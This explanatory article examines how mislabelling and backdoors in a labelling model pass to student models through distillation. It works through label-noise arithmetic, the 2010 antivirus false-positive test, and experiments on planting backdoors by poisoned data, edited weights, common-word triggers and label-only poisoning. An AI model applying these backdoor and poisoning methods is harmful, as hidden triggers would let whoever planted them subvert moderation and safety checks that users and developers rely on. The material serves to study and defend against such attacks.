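# How a compromised classifier passes its blind spots to a student model trained on its labels

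## Classifiers that label training data for other models

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed set. A moderation classifier, for example, labels messages as harmful or harmless. To train most classifiers, developers gather inputs that are already labelled and run a procedure that adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs closely match those labels.

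People used to write most training labels by hand, but many developers now get them from another model. The labeller is the classifier that produces the labels, and the student is the model trained on them. A labeller can be a purpose-built classifier or a general language model given written instructions for sorting the inputs. Training a student to reproduce another model's outputs is called distillation, and researchers in that field call the labeller the "teacher". The student is trained on the labeller's mistakes as if they were correct labels.

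A hard label names a single class, such as "harmless". A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 0.55 harmless and 0.45 harmful. Converting soft labels to hard ones loses information. Messages with a 0.55 and a 0.99 probability of being harmless both get the label "harmless", so a developer who receives only the hard labels cannot tell which classifications were close.

### Why developers use machine labels

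Developers use models to label training data mainly because it costs less than paying people. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the task of identifying hostility to immigrants in comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 for $316, or roughly 8 cents each. The researchers trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. For three of the four, the version trained on GPT-5.2's labels scored higher, and this was still true when the test used soft labels built from the annotators' votes. Much of the advantage came from the larger number of labels, since the two sources produced about equal results with 3,800 labels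 each.

Labeling with a language model can also save time. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports that a workflow combining a model with human work took 24 hours, compared with an estimated 69 hours for fully manual annotation.

Using the large model to label everything, instead of training a student, would cost too much at scale. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) puts the cost of one prediction between $0.00002 and $0.28 depending on the model, so labelling 100,000 items once would cost between $2 and $28,000. A platform that screens messages all day would pay this repeatedly. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) points out that small task-specific models also answer faster and need less memory.

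The usual compromise is to have an expensive model label a sample and train a cheap student on those labels to handle the rest. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) applies this method to tweets about computer security, and *LittleLearner* (2026) applies it to the training text of language models. LittleLearner's developers wanted a corpus limited to what American children learn up to fifth grade, and they estimated that having a language model label their whole web corpus would cost about $46 million. Instead, they had it label a subset, trained classifiers on those labels, and used the classifiers to filter the rest. An error in the original labels can therefore pass into the classifiers and then into any model trained on the filtered text.

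Models trained on machine-made labels vary in quality. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that classifiers trained on 48,330 machine-made labels for media bias did about as well as classifiers trained on human labels, and better than the language models that had supplied the labels. Merdjanovska and colleagues got worse results in named entity recognition, which means finding names of people, places, diseases and so on in text. Their students scored within about three points of the labeller, and 9 to 17 points below students trained on clean labels. All of these scores are averages over a whole test set, so a model can score well and still do badly on one kind of input.

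### Measuring a blind spot

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Recall is the share of a class that the classifier finds, such as the fraction of harmful messages that it marks as harmful. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property, such as a subject, a dialect or an image background.

A blind spot is a slice of the data on which a classifier is wrong far more often than elsewhere. In detection work, the classifier usually has low recall on that slice, meaning it misses much of what it should flag. Low recall across all the data is not a blind spot, and it is sometimes deliberate. The *LittleLearner* filter keeps only 35–42% of suitable documents in two benchmarks, because its developers preferred losing good text to admitting text above the intended level.

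In a hypothetical example, a labeller labels 100,000 messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. Of the 100,000, 1,000 are about a single subject, and half of those are harmful. The labeller marks 450 of these 500 harmful messages as harmless and labels every other message correctly.

| | All messages | The slice | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Harmful messages | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
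| Harmful messages found | 9,550 | 50 | 9,500 |
| Wrong labels | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.55% | 55% | 100% |
| Recall | 95.5% | 10% | 100% |

The overall figures stay high for a simple arithmetical reason. Overall recall is the average of the recall on each slice, weighted by the slice's share of the harmful messages. Here the slice holds 5% of them:

overall recall = 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 10% = 95.5%

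A labeller that missed every harmful message on the subject would still have an overall recall of 95% and an accuracy of 99.5%. If fewer of the harmful messages were on that subject, missing them all would lower both figures even less.

The same accuracy and overall recall could also occur in a harmless or nearly harmless case. If the 450 misses fell at random among all 10,000 harmful messages, about 22 would land in the slice. Recall there would be about 95.5%, the same as elsewhere, and the labeller would have no blind spot. Accuracy and overall recall do not distinguish this scattered error from systematic error, in which the wrong labels are concentrated on one slice. They also do not show whether 450 wrong labels in 100,000 are enough to give a student the same blind spot, which depends on the conditions of training.

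These calculations also assume that somebody knows the true class of each message. If the labeller supplies both the training and test labels, a student that copies all 450 mistakes scores 100%, both on the slice and outside it. Detecting these mistakes requires reference labels from a trusted source independent of the labeller. Even good reference labels have limits on contested subjects. In the TikTok study, an expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments agreed with the majority of the crowdworkers on 88.3% of them.

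A backdoor is a blind spot that somebody planted, and its trigger is the input feature that activates it, such as a phrase, a date, or a mark in an image. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoored model as one that has learned a conditional instruction, and notes that such models behave normally under almost all conditions. A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model gives the planted wrong answer. If somebody had planted the blind spot in the example, with the subject as the trigger, the rate would be 450 out of 500 harmful messages, or 90%. The rate excludes the 500 harmless messages on the subject because "harmless" is the correct answer for them. Including them would raise the figure to 95% and overstate the attack's success.

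### How a labeller comes to have a blind spot

A labeller can acquire a blind spot in four ways: honest error, poisoned training data, altered weights, or dishonesty by the person or model assigning the labels. The student receives much the same wrong labels in every case. Data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of the trained model, can therefore start from the labels without a theory of who caused the errors. The cause matters more when repairing the labeller.

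A classifier can make systematic errors without an attacker. Hakimi and colleagues sorted their comments into 22 topics and compared how often language models and human annotators found hostility in each. On border control, two language models, each in two configurations, exceeded the human rate by 45 to 63 percentage points. The researchers think the models relied on a shortcut, because words about borders tend to appear alongside negative language whatever the writer's position. The models flagged comments that people considered acceptable, which is the opposite of the error in the 100,000-message example, but the problem was equally hard to notice because its effect on the overall scores was negligible. Part of the gap may come from the annotators, who often disagreed with one another on contested topics, and the researchers say that expert review would be needed to separate the annotators'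 errors from the models'.

The wording of the instructions can create or remove such an error. When GPT-5.2 answered one general question about each comment, its rate on welfare and economic competition was 28.7 points above the human rate. When it answered two narrower questions, first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Merdjanovska and colleagues found a similar effect when models labelled names in text. On one data set, changing the prompt changed the same model's most common mistake from inventing names to assigning them the wrong type. On a biomedical data set, however, missed names were the most common error under every prompt they tried. A developer's check of a labeller therefore covers only the instructions used in that check.

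A labeller is a trained model, so an attacker who poisons its training data, by adding or changing examples, can teach it a wrong answer for a chosen kind of input. Few developers collect all of that data themselves, and many start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, that another organisation produced. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues), a Microsoft security report of 12 November 2026, warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which an outsider's commands run on the victim's machine, and other malicious activity. The report concerns coding agents, which are models that write and run software, so it is not direct evidence about classifiers. It does show that security staff at a major vendor are concerned about the supply of data and weights, and labellers draw on the same supply.

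*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cites research showing that backdoors in pretrained models can survive later adaptation and carry over to other tasks. It adds that signatures, model cards and similar records of origin improve transparency but do not establish that a model behaves safely. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model with a backdoor to label data could therefore inherit a blind spot that appears nowhere in the team's own data.

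An intruder can also edit a model's weights directly, without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, gave a capable agent a hidden backdoor. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the altered agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations until the trigger appeared. The intruder needs permission to change the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide, so models built in-house are also exposed. Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the technique.

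This demonstration also involved an agent, but a neural-network labeller is also a file of weights, and there is no obvious reason it would be safer in storage. A trusted original is worth keeping because other AI agents could spot the suspicious edits when told to look for them, but could do so reliably only by comparing the file with the unmodified weights. An implant of this kind tends to make large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shifts weights broadly.

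That leaves dishonesty, in which the annotator or model can judge the input correctly but gives a different answer. Nothing has malfunctioned, so inspecting the training data or the weights may not reveal the problem. An early, well-documented case comes from the antivirus industry.

### The antivirus test of 2010

Antivirus products are classifiers that label files as malicious or clean. Vendors can see one another's labels on VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through many scanners. Around the start of 2010, the Russian vendor Kaspersky set out to show that its competitors were copying labels. Kaspersky reported in Securelist's *On the way to better testing* that it created 20 clean files, deliberately flagged ten as malicious and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over several days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files. Reuters gave the same figures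 in a 2015 investigation. A German computer magazine had earlier run a similar test on one clean file with Kaspersky's help, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it.

Kaspersky acted as the dishonest labeller and the vendors that followed it as the students, even if some copied the verdicts by hand or by rule and trained no model. The figure of 14 may overstate the copying, because Kaspersky conceded that aggressive heuristics, rules that treat anything unusual as suspect, probably explained some of the detections. Its account gives no count of detections for the ten files it had left unflagged, which would have shown how many came from heuristics. The rival vendor ESET objected in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one had marked them merely as "suspicious". ESET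 also passed on a report that at least two products later flagged a trivial new program built with the same compiler and settings. If the fake detections were the cause, which ESET raised only as a question, the error had spread from the copied files to others that resembled them.

Kaspersky blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers with hundreds of thousands of files could not examine each one, so they decided which were malicious partly by pooling the verdicts of existing scanners. A vendor that correctly passed a clean file lost marks whenever its competitors had flagged it, so copying their error improved its score. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement on Securelist, an analyst from each company agreed that false alarms could cascade from one vendor to the next and that this seriously biased comparative tests.

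Two anonymous former employees told Reuters that after the demonstration, Kaspersky secretly tricked rivals into flagging clean files, which the company strongly denied. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's head of antimalware research, described finding thousands of good files that somebody had altered to look bad. Reuters found no evidence tying Kaspersky to the incident that had alerted him. "Our systems were based on trust," he said of the industry. By 2015, security executives considered the problem much smaller, partly because vendors had become slower to accept a competitor's verdict. AV-Comparatives (2025), an antivirus testing laboratory, was still rejecting complaints from vendors who argued that a file must be malware because other vendors detected it, and said it increasingly sees vendors copy each other's detections.

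## Working out what a student copies from its labeller

In the 100,000-message example, the 450 wrong labels make up less than half a percent of the data. Whether they give a student the same blind spot depends on the labels of similar messages, because training pushes the student towards the label that similar inputs usually received.

### From labels to decisions

For each message, the student outputs a number q, its probability that the message is harmful. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that depends on q and the labeller's label but not on whether the message is actually harmful. The loss equals −log q when the labeller marked the message harmful and −log(1 − q) when the labeller marked it harmless. It is near zero if the student gave the label a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

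Take a group of messages so alike that the student gives them all the same q, and let a be the share of them that the labeller marked harmful. The average loss over the group is

loss = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

The derivative of the loss with respect to q is −a/q + (1 − a)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = a. The loss is therefore lowest when the student's output equals the share of the group that the labeller marked harmful. If that share is 0.1, the loss is 2.08 at q = 0.9, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.33 at q = 0.1, and it rises again as q falls below 0.1.

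If x is the input, y its true class and ỹ the label it received, training drives the student towards P(ỹ | x), the probability of each label given the input, rather than P(y | x). *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) describes cross-entropy as a workable substitute for searching directly for the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible. When some labels in the data are wrong, the search finds the classifier whose predictions differ least often from the labels given, including the wrong ones.

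The student then picks the more probable class, which with two classes is the label that more than half of the group received. If every message in the group is truly harmful, the student gets all of them right when the error rate is below 50% and all of them wrong when it is above 50%. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves more generally that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones exactly when the errors don't change the most probable class at each input.

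The limit is lower for ambiguous inputs. If only 60% of the messages in a group are truly harmful and the labeller misses one in five of them, 48% of the group is labelled "harmful", and the student classifies the whole group as harmless.

With more than two classes, the right label only has to be the most common one. In a ten-class problem, it stays the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong, provided the errors fall equally on the other nine classes. If they all fall on one class, the limit is 50%, as with two classes. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calls the number of classes that receive the errors their "spread", and shows that for errors of this kind the limit depends on the spread, not on the total number of classes.

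### The 450 labels, scattered and concentrated

Assume the student can tell harmful messages from harmless ones and can recognise the slice's subject, but cannot tell harmful messages on that subject apart. If the 450 wrong labels fall at random among the 10,000 harmful messages, 4.5% of similar messages carry a wrong label. The student's output for them is about 0.955, so it marks them all as harmful and corrects all of the labeller's mistakes. If the 450 fall on the 500 harmful messages in the slice, 90% of similar messages carry a wrong label. The student's output for them is 0.10, so it misses all 500, including the 50 that the labeller caught.

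| | Errors scattered | Errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among similar harmful messages | 4.5% | 90% |
| Student's probability that such a message is harmful | 0.955 | 0.10 |
| Labeller's recall on the slice | about 95.5% | 10% |
| Student's recall on the slice | 100% | 0% |
| Labeller's overall accuracy | 99.55% | 99.55% |
| Student's overall accuracy | 100% | 99.5% |

A developer with no reference labels, who can only measure agreement with the labeller, would prefer the worse student. The student that misses the whole slice agrees with the labeller on 99.95% of the messages, differing only on the 50 that the labeller caught. The student that corrects all the labeller's mistakes agrees on 99.55%.

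In this idealised calculation, 251 wrong labels on the slice do as much damage as 450, and 249 do none. The threshold is less sharp in real training, partly because a student may have only a few similar examples to learn from. If a labeller has an independent 30% chance of mislabelling each message of some kind, most labels in a group of five will be wrong 16% of the time, compared with under 2% of the time for a group of 25.

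The student's probabilities can distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones even when its decisions don't. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) models labels whose chance of being wrong varies with the input. It assumes that, at each input, the chances of flipping a harmful label and a harmless one add up to less than 1, which leaves some signal to learn from. The slice meets this condition, with rates of 90% and 0%, yet the student misses every harmful message in it. The student still outputs 0.10 for harmful messages on the subject and almost 0 for harmless ones. A much lower cut-off on that subject would separate the two, but the developer would have to know about the blind spot to set it.

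### What counts as similar

The student's recall falls from 10% to zero only if it can't distinguish the 50 caught messages from the 450 missed ones. If the 50 all contain a slur that the labeller detects, the student can treat them as a separate group whose labels are all correct, and its recall on the slice will match the labeller's 10%.

By contrast, a student that cannot recognise the subject at all will treat the 500 messages like the other 9,500 harmful ones. The label error rate among the messages it sees as similar is then 4.5%, and the student finds them all. Similarity therefore depends on the student as well as the data, which is one reason some students outperform their labellers.

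A student may also memorise individual labels. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, worked out how much this matters for a simplified student, in which training adjusts only the last layer of the network and all examples of a class are equally similar. They found that the output for a training example is a weighted sum:

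output = u × (the example's own label) + v × (average label of its class) + (1 − u − v) × (equal probability for every class)

The student corrects a wrongly labelled example only if the average is strong enough to override the example's own label. For this to happen, the correct label's share of the average must exceed each wrong label's share by more than u/v. With two classes and v twice as large as u, the gap must exceed 50 percentage points, so the student corrects errors only if fewer than 25% of the labels are wrong. Training a second model on the first one's soft outputs raises v relative to u. In this example, v becomes eight times u and the limit rises to about 44%. Further rounds bring the limit closer to 50%, but they also flatten the output until the classes are hard to tell apart.

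A new message has no label in the training data, so the student's prediction depends on the average label of similar messages. If the slice forms a group in the student's features, a student that has memorised the 50 correct labels could show 10% recall on its training messages and 0% on new ones. A recall test should therefore use messages the student did not train on.

### What soft labels change

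When the labeller supplies probabilities (soft labels) instead of single classes, the same derivation shows that the student's output is their average over the group. Suppose the labeller gave the 450 missed messages a 0.48 probability of being harmful and the 50 caught ones 0.80. The average is 0.512, so the student catches all 500, although the labeller caught only 50. If the labeller was confident and gave 0.02 and 0.98 instead, the average is 0.116 and the student misses them all. Soft labels can help the student catch harmful messages in a group where the labeller was unsure, but they do little against confident errors, including those from a backdoor that produces high confidence in the wrong class.

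Soft labels also vary less from example to example than hard ones, which helps when similar inputs are few. The review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports an analysis showing that the best labeller to learn from is the one whose probabilities come closest to the true ones, which is not necessarily the most accurate one.

### Inputs that the training data does not cover

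The loss is a sum over training examples, so the derivation determines the student's output only for inputs like those in the data. Two students with the same loss can give different answers on other inputs. Formal results on noisy labels have a similar restriction. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) shows that a classifier learned from a selected set of correctly labelled examples can match the best classifier for the full data, provided the selected set covers the same inputs as the full data.

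This matters most for backdoors. If none of the student's training messages contain the trigger, the 50% rule doesn't predict how the student will treat messages that do. That depends on how the student generalises from other messages. In experiments, mislabelling a slice of the data creates a blind spot, while leaving the slice out mostly does not, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

### A comparison at equal error rates

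Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared scattered and concentrated errors. They trained Laya, a model that picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples. Khan and Misri replaced some of these labels with wrong ones and tested the result on 1,065 items whose labels they did not change. For scattered errors, they chose a wrong option at random. For concentrated errors, they always replaced a given option with the one that models trained on the original labels most often confused with it. They ran the same test on a simple classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences.

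| Labels replaced | Change in Laya's accuracy (points) | Change in the simple classifier's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, scattered | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| 20%, scattered | −3.4 | −6.9 |
| 40%, scattered | −8.7 | −19.5 |
| 20%, concentrated | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| 40%, concentrated | not run | −35.1 |

Concentrated errors reduced accuracy more than scattered errors at the same rate, as the derivation predicts. The simple classifier's accuracy also collapsed as the concentrated errors approached 50%. But both models lost accuracy at 20%, where the idealised rule predicts no loss. Real students evidently do not average perfectly over similar examples, and some options in this data had only 22 examples. A developer should treat 50% as the point where the student fully adopts an error, and expect some loss of accuracy well below it.

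The difference in harm between the two kinds of error is uncertain, partly because each of Laya's results with altered labels comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also used the test items to decide which options were easily confused, which could exaggerate the harm from concentrated errors. They ran no version in which all the errors went to one unrelated option, so some of the extra harm may come from the options being easy to confuse rather than from the concentration itself.

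Laya's confidence also changed roughly as the derivation predicts. With 40% of the labels replaced at random, its average confidence fell to about 54%, close to the 60% of labels that were still correct, even though it answered 78% of the test items correctly. Part of this drop may instead come from the procedure that adjusts Laya's probabilities after training, which used the same damaged labels.

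Khan and Misri's data also hints at the kind of error real labellers make. A second language model disagreed with the test labels on 3.5% of the items. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on questions with named options, it chose the same easily confused option that the researchers had used for concentrated errors. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, list other recurring error patterns from earlier research, including a preference for options early in a list and difficulty with specialised vocabulary. A developer therefore has little reason to assume that a language model's mistakes are scattered.

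### Missed and invented names

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how far students repeat a language model's mistakes in named entity recognition. They used four data sets: OntoNotes, with 18 types of name; NoiseBench and Wikigold, with four each; and BC5CDR, which covers chemicals and diseases. They scored the models by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported names that are correct). The students in this comparison were copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text model.

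| Data set | Student's F1, clean labels | Student's F1, labeller's labels | Labeller's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

Because the similar scores of labeller and student do not prove that the student copied particular errors, the researchers also ran the labeller on the test texts and measured how many of the student's errors fell where the labeller had also erred. The share was 78.9% for missed names, 81.1% for names with partly wrong boundaries (such as a surname without the first name), 63.4% for invented names, and 55.1% for names of the wrong type. Some of this overlap is not copying, because a student trained on clean labels would also fail on some of the hardest names.

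Merdjanovska and colleagues do not test why students share more of the labeller's omissions than of its inventions. This may be because most words in a text are not names. When the labeller misses a name, the word gets the same label as nearly all the other words, so the error fits what the student learns from the rest of the data. Labelling an ordinary word as a name goes against that pattern, and the student will copy the error only if the labeller repeats it on similar words. Omissions may also be more regular, for instance if the labeller reads its instructions as excluding a whole kind of name. If the same holds for moderation, where harmful messages are rare, a labeller's misses are more likely to reach the student than its false alarms.

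The researchers also tried to stop the copying during training. Their method leaves a word out of the loss if the student's current prediction disagrees with the label and the student's confidence is below a threshold. It estimates the threshold from the training data, so it needs no clean labels. One version checks only words that the labeller left unmarked, to catch omissions, while another checks only words it marked as names.

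With DistilBERT, a smaller text model, the best version for each data set raised average F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points over ordinary training. The largest gain on a single set of labels was 4.6 points, on a version of Wikigold in which 64% of the labeller's errors were invented names. In 9 of 12 label sets, the best version targeted the labeller's most common type of error. Applying one threshold to all words usually lowered F1, and on BC5CDR it cut the average from 69.6 to 64.4. The developer therefore needs to know which type of error is most common, and measuring that still requires a small set of clean labels.

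Students trained on clean labels scored 11 to 17 points higher than those trained normally on the labeller's labels, and the method recovered only about 5% to 12% of that gap. Leaving out every wrongly labelled word, which requires knowing the correct labels, brought scores on NoiseBench close to those from clean labels. The method falls short largely because it always keeps a word when the student's prediction agrees with the label, and a student that has learned a consistent error agrees with the wrong label. The method is therefore least useful against a blind spot that the student has already learned.

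### Copied mishearings

Speech recognition gives some examples of copied errors. In *Pseudo2Real*, Lin, Li Liang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on machine transcripts of English spoken in ten African accents. In one training recording, the labeller transcribed "said" as "side", and the student later wrote "side" for "said" in a different sentence. The labeller turned "survived" into "as a vif", and the student turned "survives" into "is a vice". The student had transcribed "survives" correctly before it trained on the machine transcripts. The labeller also added the words "full stop" to the end of a sentence, and the student did the same elsewhere.

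The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they say nothing about how common it is. They do show that training can introduce a specific error while average performance improves. For the smallest Whisper model, training on machine transcripts cut the average word error rate from 106.5% to 89.3%. (The rate can exceed 100% because it counts invented words.)

Removing transcripts in which the labeller had low confidence made little difference, since a labeller can be confident about a regular mistake. It lowered the smallest model's error rate only to 88.7%, and it raised a larger model's from 47.2% to 48.8%. Lin and colleagues got better results by using a set of accents for which they also had human transcripts. They trained one copy of the model on the human transcripts and another on the machine transcripts, then added the difference between the two copies' weights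 to the student for the other accents. This cut the error rate to 57.7% for the smallest model and 45.0% for the larger one. The correction also worked on accents it was not built from, which suggests that many of the errors were regular. However, on Hausa-accented speech, it raised the larger model's error rate from 58.2% to 78.0%.

### Training on two candidate labels

A labeller's second choice can contain information that its first choice lacks. Jeong and Chung studied students trained on the labeller's two most probable classes, weighted equally. In their setting, the labeller is a model trained on noisy labels, so its output mixes an example's own label with the average for its class.

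Suppose a group of images all belong to class A, but only 40% are labelled A, while 35% are labelled B and 25% C. A student trained on the labeller's top choice may still get the images labelled B wrong, because A's 5-point lead over B may be too small to override the images' own labels. Now suppose the student trains on the labeller's top two choices, weighted equally, and these are A and B for the images labelled A, B and A for those labelled B, and C and A for those labelled C. Class A is in every pair and receives 50% of the total weight, against 37.5% for B and 12.5% for C. Each mislabelled image's own target also gives A as much weight as the wrong class. Jeong and Chung prove that, under their assumptions, the student then gets every image right as long as the correct label is the most common, however small its lead.

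The test used CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. With 85% of the labels wrong at random, the labeller scored 35.3%, a student trained on its soft labels scored 38.3%, and a student trained on pairs scored 42.2%. With 70% wrong, the student trained on pairs did no better than the one trained on soft labels (52.0% against 52.9%).

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, applied the idea to language models by asking GPT-3.5 for every label that might fit. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, GPT-3.5 gave the correct label for 71% of the training questions when asked for a single answer, and included it for 89% when asked to list candidates. A student trained on the candidates scored 87.8% on the test questions, compared with 81.0% for one trained on the single answers and 97.8% for one trained on human labels. On five other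 data sets, training on candidates instead of single answers raised the student's score by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

Most of that improvement came from how the student used the candidates. During training, Xia and colleagues repeatedly shifted weight towards the candidates to which the student assigned the highest probability, and they filtered out examples where its prediction was not among them. With equal weights and no filtering, the student scored 82.5% on TREC. On a set of bank customers' queries it scored 71.4%, worse than the 72.4% from single answers.

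Candidate labels offer little protection against the blind spot in the 100,000 messages. With only two classes, every pair of candidates contains both "harmful" and "harmless", so it carries no information. With more classes, Jeong and Chung's guarantee requires the correct label to be the most common among similar inputs, and this condition fails at an error rate of 90%. Lists like GPT-3.5's could still help in that case if the labeller includes the correct answer, but a dishonest or backdoored labeller can leave it out.

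## Judging whether a blind spot will survive training

A developer who trains a student on another model's labels seldom knows how often the labeller is wrong on a given slice, so usually cannot apply the 50% rule directly. It is easier to find out where the training inputs came from, who else labelled them, what the student had already learned and what training it will get afterwards. Most experiments on these factors use planted backdoors, because researchers who plant a blind spot know where to look for it. Many use image classifiers or chat models, so their percentages may not hold for a moderation classifier, but the direction of each effect probably will.

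### Whether the training data reaches the slice

A student can copy only the wrong labels it receives. If none of the training messages is about the blind-spot subject, the labeller has none to mislabel, and the student usually doesn't inherit the blind spot.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a backdoor passes from labeller to student. It used six backdoored versions of the language model Llama 2, each of which complied with harmful requests when its trigger appeared. Each version labelled the training data for a clean Llama 2 student. The inputs were the instructions in Alpaca, a public data set, and the labels were the labeller's probabilities for each successive word of its response. The researchers then sent 300 harmful requests to every model. With the trigger present, the labellers complied 10.3% to 93.3% of the time and the students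 0.7% to 5.7%. Three of the six students complied no more often with the trigger than without it.

The backdoors did not transfer to the students because the triggers were rare. Attackers usually choose unusual strings so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and the trigger words appeared in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. When De Muri and colleagues used triggers made of common words, the attack success rate on the students reached about 60%. The rate also rose with the share of training examples that contained words from the trigger.

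The choice of data set therefore offers some protection, but an attacker can choose triggers that work on several data sets. With triggers chosen for Alpaca alone, a student trained on Alpaca complied with 23.9% of the harmful requests. Students trained on a set of real conversations and on a set of coding tasks complied with 7.8% and 8.9%, no more than the roughly 10% for students of a clean labeller. With triggers chosen for all three data sets, the rates were 16.9% on Alpaca, 59.9% on the conversations and 36.9% on the coding tasks. A developer who trains on a well-known public data set should assume that an attacker could have anticipated that choice.

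These success rates mean little without a comparison, so the table gives results both with and without the trigger, for common-word triggers in other model families. The planted behaviour was complying with harmful requests in one test and answering in French in the other.

| Planted behaviour | Labeller and student | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 | 63.3% | 45.3% |
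| Complying | Llama 2, Llama 2 | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Complying | Llama 2, Mistral | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| French | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| French | Llama 2, Llama 2 | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| French | Llama 2, Mistral | 68.6% | 3.3% |

In the French test, the labellers answered in French 83% to 90% of the time with the trigger, and the students did so 50% to 69% of the time. The students almost never answered in French without the trigger, so the backdoor clearly reached them, though in a weaker form. The Qwen student that complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger also complied with 45.3% without it, so it had mostly become unsafe in general. The trigger made no difference for the Mistral student. General damage is easier to notice than a backdoor because an ordinary safety test would reveal it.

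### Synthetic and untrusted inputs

Training data can also reach the slice in ways the developer did not intend. Privacy law or a vendor's secrecy may leave a developer with a labeller but none of the data it was trained on. In data-free distillation, the developer trains the student on artificial or unrelated inputs instead. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested ten backdoors on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. None reached a student trained on 10,000 clean images of the same kind as the labeller's training data. With each of three data-free methods, between three and eight backdoors reached the student with a success rate above 90%.

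Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the backdoor reaches the student. In two of the methods, the labeller helps guide image generation, which may drift towards images that resemble the trigger. The remaining method cuts its training images from a single unrelated picture, and the labeller plays no part in choosing them, so the backdoor must have passed to the student through the probabilities that the labeller assigned to these odd inputs. Real inputs from the intended domain are therefore safer than synthetic ones. The same caution may apply when a language model both writes and labels the training texts, although this experiment covered only images.

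A student can pick up a backdoor from tampered training data even if the labeller is clean. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation*, reporting high success rates and little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. A developer who downloads both a labeller and a set of inputs therefore has to check each separately.

### Faults that need no trigger

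Some faults appear in a labeller's ordinary outputs, so almost any training data will pass them on. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted several such faults, including a tendency to advertise a particular shop in summaries of product reviews. They added 25 poisoned examples to the labeller's training data, 0.25% of the total. On the chosen task, the labeller then gave biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%.

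The increase is roughly what averaging would produce, since a student that tends to pick its most probable answer will turn a majority of biased examples into a larger majority. But averaging does not explain what happened when the researchers planted a bias without tying it to one task. On tasks absent from its training, the student showed that bias 6.0 to 29.2 times as often as the labeller did. The student had evidently learned the bias more broadly than the labeller had. Even if a labeller rarely shows a bias, its student may therefore show it more often, at least for language models that write free text. Filters for odd wording, bias detectors and language models acting as judges all failed to catch this attack.

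### Labels designed to carry a backdoor

The rule that the training data must include examples from the affected slice has an important exception. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) planted backdoors by changing only labels, and the trigger appeared in none of the training images. With 1,000 wrong labels, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the student gave the planted answer on 99.4% of images carrying the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.8 points. The success rate was 87.2% with 500 wrong labels and 12.4% with 150.

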